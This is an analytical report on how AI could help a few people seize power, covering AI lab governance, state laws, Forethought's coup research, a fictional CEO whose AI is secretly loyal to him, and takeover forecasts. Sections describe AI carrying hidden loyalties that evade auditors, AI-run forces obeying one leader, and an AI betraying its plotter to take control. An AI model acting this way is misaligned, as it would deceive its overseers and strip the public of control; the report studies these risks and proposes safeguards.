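Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's rules formally allow something like what happened informally at OpenAI in 2023, when staff sided with the leader against the overseers. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. In October 2026, its four members were the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. People with those backgrounds might be very good at spotting an abuse of power, but they would depend on the company's staff to explain what its models can do.

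### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. Google's management can therefore replace the head of Google DeepMind much as it would any other senior manager, and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, can replace Google's chief executive. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that carry ten votes each. These gave them a majority of Alphabet's votes in 2025, although neither was chief executive.

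Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX has since listed its shares too, and The Straits Times reports that the listing concentrated power with Musk, its chief executive. Of the four leaders, he appears to be the hardest to remove. The 2017 email warned of one person being both a major owner and the chief executive of a company building AGI, and Musk now holds both roles at a different company.

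| Company | Who leads it | Who can remove the leader | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Company directors, whom the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Almost the same people sat on both boards in 2025; staff reversed the last attempt |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Company directors, most of whom the trust elects | Founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust |
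| Google DeepMind | A head who answers to Google's management | Google's chief executive | Page and Brin could support the head |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Probably nobody without his consent | Musk's control of SpaceX |

A leader who is easy to remove is safer only if the person with the power to dismiss them has different interests and would find out about misuse in time. Google's chief executive, for example, could dismiss a head of DeepMind for misusing a model or for refusing to misuse one. Anthropic's trustees are the most financially independent of these overseers. Google's managers probably have the best access to information, but their pay depends on the same products.

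### What executives say about their own companies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei included AI companies among those who might use powerful AI to seize power, though he admitted this was awkward to say as the head of one. AI companies own large data centres, know better than anyone how to use their models, and are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to influence. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, would be enough to control them. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile weapons, not to let one person use huge amounts of computing power without accounting for it, and not to use their products for propaganda.

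Amodei deserves credit for naming his own industry, but his warning does not restrict what AI companies do. He also has reasons to give it, because a company that seems worried about its own power may attract cautious customers and staff. Anthropic's share filing nine months later was more reserved. Mowshowitz reads it as mentioning existential risk only briefly and playing down the danger. He says Anthropic also presented using AI to build better AI as central to its business, and told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A group that believes it has to win a race always has a reason to put off anything that would slow it down, even if its members are sincerely worried.

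Musk has treated his own control as the safeguard. He told Tesla's investors in October 2025 that he did not feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had strong influence over it. He may be sincere, but his control protects the public only if he is the right person to trust.

All four factors from the earlier cases are present to some degree. Leaders and staff have very large sums at stake, and several of the leaders have devoted followers. These companies differ most from Aum Shinrikyo and Gottlieb's team in being less isolated. Journalists, courts and shareholders watch them closely, and their emails have been entered as evidence. This scrutiny covers their products and finances much better than their unreleased models. As with any group chosen for being powerful, we cannot infer from these factors how likely any of the companies is to do harm.

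### What state laws add

Three American states now require some outside checks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. They must also provide an anonymous channel for internal complaints, and they may not punish employees who work on safety risks for reporting a grave danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

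Illinois adds a requirement for annual independent audits, which no other state has. Its law also takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Legislators wrote these rules mainly with accidents and dangerous models in mind. California's list of reportable incidents includes theft of a model and loss of control over one, if either leads to death or injury. It doesn't clearly cover a chief executive who is authorized to use a model and secretly uses it to gain power. The most relevant check on such a person is probably an employee who notices. In ACFE's count of workplace frauds, tips exposed far more cases than external auditors did, although an AI audit would look for different things.

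California protects a whistleblower's job, but not the value of their shares. An engineer with several million dollars of stock may wipe out much of its value by reporting the chief executive to the state, even if the company never retaliates.

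## Scenarios and forecasts of a few people seizing power with AI

An engineer who keeps quiet to protect the value of shares may later speak up, which is a risk for a chief executive who plans to misuse a model. That risk would disappear if AI systems did the engineer's work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, concludes that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

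"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, considers AI that beats the best human experts at the skills most useful for taking power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. No such AI existed at the time. The paper estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of it, each working day and night. It is most concerned about leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, who already have authority that an unknown individual lacks.

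### Doing without supporters

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. According to *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, political scientists model a coup as a coordination game, in which each soldier's best choice depends on what the others do. Forethought thinks coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Robots that obeyed one leader could act without predicting what others would do.

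A leader can have AI staff of this kind only if the AI can replace soldiers or officials, an institution deploys it, and its instructions put the leader's orders first. The people who write those instructions need not be planning a coup. Forethought imagines an army that hurriedly buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't settle which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order.

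An AI system might also secretly serve someone. No case has been publicly confirmed in a deployed system, and Forethought judged in 2025 that a prominent model would be very hard to compromise this way, because colleagues would notice the large amount of technical work required. A secret loyalty leads to a coup only if colleagues and auditors both miss it and a government or army then relies on the model. Forethought expects concealment to become easier once AI does most of the research. A loyal system could also help build its successors, so one person's decision inside a company might eventually affect an army's weapons. Detection will improve too, and the researchers do not claim that concealment is certain to defeat it.

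Someone with exclusive access to the strongest AI might be able to seize power without placing any of it in the army. This scenario requires one project to be far ahead of the rest and a few people to control its best systems. There were already few leading projects. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number further, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security.

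Companies also have good reasons to restrict their most dangerous systems. In 2026 Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos to its own staff and selected outside organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Such a restriction protects the public from criminals, but it also means that only a few people have the tool. A chief executive might insist on using the strongest systems without monitoring, and employees would find it hard to refuse.

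### The proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends training AI to obey the law and arranging military command so that no one person controls enough AI weapons for a coup. The military could keep the ordinary chain of command, with junior officers each in charge of a few weapons, or let large groups of weapons act together only after several people have approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. It also wants an off-switch that works whether or not the AI cooperates.

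They recommend that outsiders check models for secret loyalties by examining their internal workings, training data and training code. They also say that separate human teams should control separate stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and that security rules should bind senior executives as well as junior staff. Armies should buy from several suppliers, and those suppliers should use AI from different projects, because otherwise one compromised model could affect all of their products.

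To prevent exclusive access, companies would disclose what their internal models can do and how they use their computing power. They would also share strong systems with auditors, employees and legislators from every major party. Sharing systems this widely conflicts with the lesson of the unilateralist's curse, since each additional person who can use a system that designs weapons might misuse it. Forethought would therefore share tools for planning strategy widely but give hacking tools first to people who defend important systems. Weapons research would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee it.

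It can also be hard to tell what obeying the law requires. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each insist that the other is acting illegally, and an AI soldier would have to choose between them or do nothing. Strict rules may also make AI less useful, which gives a leader an excuse to remove the rules.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that removing some of them would require other people's consent. For example, a government cannot rewrite the terms on which a company supplies it. Its researchers also think many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. That fits the Swiss experiments, in which leaders with extra power were more likely to act selfishly. Their view is less reassuring about the few people who actively look for an opportunity.

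### A chief executive who takes power quietly

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published a story in 2025 about a fictional chief executive who takes power without a coup. He runs the leading American AI company and fears that the government will push him aside. In 2027 he arranges for the company's AI to be secretly loyal to him. Some employees unwittingly help, but no other human knows the plan.

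The government then sets up a committee to oversee the company, and the chief executive loses much of his formal authority. This hardly matters, because the committee takes advice from the AI. The government merges rival American projects into his, and the AI spreads through the economy, the civil service and the army. It helps every ambitious person who asks, but it gives him and his allies a little more help and makes social media slightly more favorable to him.

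A politician close to the chief executive wins the presidency in 2028 and appoints him as an adviser. The executive gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to himself. By the end, he resembles a Japanese shogun, who ruled while the emperor kept the title. The country is peaceful and prosperous, although the AI Futures Project says a real takeover of this kind could turn out much worse.

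The story depends on several assumptions:

- Researchers solve alignment in time, which means that AI systems end up with the goals their developers intend.
- Checking what goals an AI has is harder than giving it goals, so nobody detects the loyalty.
- One company and one country are clearly ahead of everyone else.
- The chief executive wants power and decides to take it when he can.
- AI becomes far better at politics than any human, on roughly the schedule in *AI 2027*.

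The first two assumptions are in tension, because if nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to know that it has the right ones. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this but says many people at leading AI companies seem to hold both views.

If all the assumptions held, one person could combine great reach, long secrecy, lasting effects and no human confidants, which no one in the historical cases clearly did. But the chief executive starts out rich, well known and in charge of the world's most important company. The story gives no reason to think someone without such a position could do the same.

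### The forecasts and their conditions

Members of the AI Futures Project gave estimates ranging from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over. Their estimates would be higher if they also counted small groups.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026), published by Forethought in November, estimates the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. A group counts only if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it from power. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment.

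Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, puts the chance of AI taking over at about 50% if people build it as quickly and easily as they can (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes people will be more careful than that.

| Forecaster | Outcome | Condition | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project members | A chief executive becomes dictator | AI does not take over | 2–20% |
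| Torges | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century, alignment solved | About 23% |
| Torges | The same, by routes that involve only a company leader | Superintelligence this century, alignment solved | About 8% |
| Christiano | AI takes over | People build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |

Torges's 8% falls within the AI Futures Project's range of 2–20%, but the two figures measure different things. Torges excludes worlds where progress stalls and nobody ever builds superintelligence, which are also worlds where AI fails to take over. He also counts groups of up to 24 people, whereas the 2–20% is for one person. He says his figures would be lower for groups of fewer than five, but doesn't say how much lower.

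To get an overall probability from Torges's estimate, we multiply it by the chance that his conditions hold. Suppose there is an 80% chance of superintelligence this century and, if it comes, a 50% chance that researchers solve alignment in time. The 23% then becomes about 9%, and the 8% becomes about 3%. If the chance of solving alignment is only 20%, the 23% becomes less than 4%. These results exclude power grabs that happen when the conditions fail, such as one that uses weaker AI.

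Most of the risk in Torges's estimate involves a head of government. The two largest risks are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. He assigns less risk to company leaders acting without a government's help, because their own government can see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them.

### Where the numbers come from

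Torges gave each route a probability range, based partly on intuition and partly on a simple model whose inputs were also intuitions. He then added up the midpoints. The autocratic route, for example, has a range of 2% to 10%, so it adds 6 percentage points to the total. Adding the midpoints is reasonable because only one group can end up with permanent control of the future.

Torges puts the chance of a single country gaining a decisive advantage over all the others at about 70%, though he is fairly uncertain. This estimate affects every route except one, in which the leaders of the most powerful states make a deal with one another. If the true figure were 35%, his total would fall from 23% to roughly 12%.

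Small differences of opinion also compound quickly. Suppose a plotter has to overcome four obstacles. The plot succeeds 6% of the time if the chance of overcoming each one is 50%, and 24% of the time if it is 70%. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the chance of, say, deceiving a future auditor is nearer 50% or 70%.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes a broader criticism of such forecasts. It says that people tend to trust a number more than a verbal judgement because most probabilities they meet come from a tested method. Estimates of the risk that AI destroys humanity do not, so in the essay's view they are only guesses that look like measurements. The essay is about extinction, but nobody has tested a method for predicting AI-assisted seizures of the whole world either. *We're all going to die?* adds that lottery odds describe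 a known distribution, whereas an unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases to calculate odds from, so a number for it can express only how confident someone feels.

The forecasts are not independent either. The AI Futures Project's story draws heavily on the 2025 Forethought report, and Torges says much of his analysis is already in that report. If the report contains a mistake, both may share it. Even so, members of one small team who had talked through the same scenario gave estimates that differed by a factor of ten, which shows how little the evidence constrains the answer.

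Torges's estimates are more useful for comparing routes than for their total. Someone who thinks governments would be slow to restrain AI companies can raise the 8%, for example. Torges may also be right that heads of government are a bigger danger than company leaders, even if all his numbers are wrong.

### Whether hidden persuasion would be enough

Some readers of the AI Futures Project's story doubted that slightly biased media and slightly worse advice for rivals could make anyone a dictator. One guessed that such subtle influence could multiply a person's odds of success by ten at most. That would raise a 1 in 1,000 chance to about 1 in 100, but it would raise a 10% chance to about 53%, because odds of 1:9 would become 10:9. The same help would therefore matter far more to a famous chief executive than to an unknown person.

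The sceptical reader also doubted that TikTok could have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power by adjusting its feed, since people who are losing power tend to notice that something is wrong. The story's defenders reply that its AI would be millions of coordinated copies that know what every politician wants and could influence far more than a feed. The sceptic conceded that an AI wildly better than humans at politics would probably succeed. Others doubt that AI will become that skilled at politics so soon, or that the skill would be so useful.

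Existing experiments can't settle this, because nobody has tested an AI like the one in the story. They show that AI can change average opinions and most of the effect fades within months, but persuading a particular minister to dismiss a particular adviser is a different task. A biased channel might decide a close election, but the story depends on a long series of such successes.

### Whether governments and rivals would stop it

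The American government has already acted against an AI company. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June, according to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*. A company that depends on American data centres and customers could not easily defy such an order.

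Governments may still fail to notice a plot inside a company. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that the heads of the largest AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, which may depend on the executives they oversee, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. Governments may pay more attention as AI becomes more powerful. The AI Futures Project thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could stop a chief executive from taking over, and that this would be easier than preventing an AI takeover.

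None of this helps if the plotter is the head of government, which is the case for most of the risk Torges describes. Legislators, courts, soldiers and voters then have to provide the protection. AI may help some of them too. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, argues that AI gives activists new ways to organise and makes it much harder for autocrats to hide corruption. But exposing a ruler's plans has little effect if the ruler no longer needs the help of anyone who might be shocked by them.

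Rival AI companies could also restrain one another. If several have systems of similar strength, each can examine the others' work, and an army can use one company's AI to monitor another's. This is why Forethought advises against merging American AI development into a single project unless there is no other way to reduce some greater danger. A merger might reduce racing and make theft harder, but it would also remove the only outsiders able to understand the leading project's systems. In the AI Futures Project's story, the chief executive is safe from his American rivals only after the government merges their projects into his.

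Rivals may also prefer to share power. Two of the routes Torges describes are coalitions, one between a democratic leader and an AI company and one between the leaders of the most powerful states. He applies the limit of 25 people to the whole coalition in each case. A coalition has more people who might reveal the plan, but it also brings in the outsiders who would have been most able to object.

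### Whether the AI would give up the power

Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it completely at the moment when it could most easily betray them. The AI Futures Project points out that a loyal AI helping a chief executive and a disloyal one using him would look almost the same from outside. The difference might become clear only after the AI had control of the army. This should alarm a careful plotter, and the AI Futures Project suggests it may deter some people.

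The risk that the AI would take power for itself would not deter everyone. A chief executive who has spent years telling investors that the company's AI is safe may believe it, and one who expects a rival to act first may decide to take the risk. Forethought thinks such a coup might succeed for a while before the AI took over. Everyone else would lose their say whether the plotter or the AI ended up in power, so this objection offers the public only limited reassurance.

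### How much human work is left

A plotter can do without human staff only if AI can do all the work that matters. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had said that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development, according to *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The companies are measuring different things, so we can't tell from these figures which has automated more. At both companies, though, people still seem to do or direct most of the work, so many of them could notice something odd.

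The 88% is weaker protection than it sounds, because a person can guide a piece of work without understanding everything the AI did, and reviewers may check less carefully as the AI gets better. It is also an average over all code changes, whereas a plotter would need to automate only the few that affect a model's loyalties. Such figures are still worth collecting, and according to *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants governments to receive reports on how much of this work AI companies have automated.

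Governments are trying to automate too. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of the federal government's operations within two years. Officials can resist such plans. A Chinese system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

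The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier doubt that automation can free a ruler from depending on people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge whether they do it honestly. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. An engineer who delayed a few of the systems' warnings during a revolt could bring down the ruler.

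In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition would shrink to a few engineers who are very hard to replace. Depending on them would limit a ruler's power, but it may not protect the public, because the engineers could demand a share of the power instead of restoring anyone's rights. The limit would disappear if AI learned to maintain itself. Gunitsky spoke to one prominent AI researcher who was convinced this would happen soon.

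Most autocracies cannot build the strongest AI and will have to rent it from abroad. For example, OpenAI and Oracle will run a giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi. Foreign suppliers have no family ties to rival factions, so they are less likely to join a plot against the ruler. But they answer to their own government, which could cut off the service.

### Losing influence without a plotter

People could also lose power without anyone planning to take it from them, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. In an interview with Qureshi in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, one of the Forethought researchers, pointed out that many people concentrate on deliberate power grabs, such as coups, and argued that slower changes matter as well. Torges leaves these changes out of his 23%.

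A seizure of power with AI could begin with ordinary business decisions. Workers receive about 55% of national income, according to *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, and the rest goes to owners of capital, who are far fewer. If a company replaces staff with cheaper AI, some of the money that used to pay wages goes to owners instead. Each company may have a legal reason to do this, and a company that refuses may lose customers to one that does not.

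Governments would then collect less tax from wages and more from companies that own AI. States that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable to their citizens because they do not need their taxes. Forethought expects AI revenue to have a similar effect. People might keep the right to vote while losing the power to strike, refuse to serve in the army or withhold taxes. This would also make a later coup easier, even if the earlier changes were unrelated to it.

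The world is still far from such a concentration of power. 80,000 Hours notes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income. Past technologies usually created jobs as well as destroying them, but *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* argues that earlier machines mostly complemented human workers, whereas the largest AI companies want to build AI that surpasses people at everything. This argument depends more on whether they succeed than on whether anyone at those companies wants to rule.

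Leak models don't apply to gradual disempowerment, because there is no secret to leak. An auditor looking for secret loyalties would find none, and there would be no ringleader to arrest. But people can respond without having to uncover anything first. Wages and tax revenue are public, and voters who dislike the trend can ask for different taxes, or for laws that reserve certain decisions for people, while their votes still count. Gradual disempowerment also might not put a few people in charge. If owners and officials come to leave every important decision to AI, they may lose control along with everyone else.
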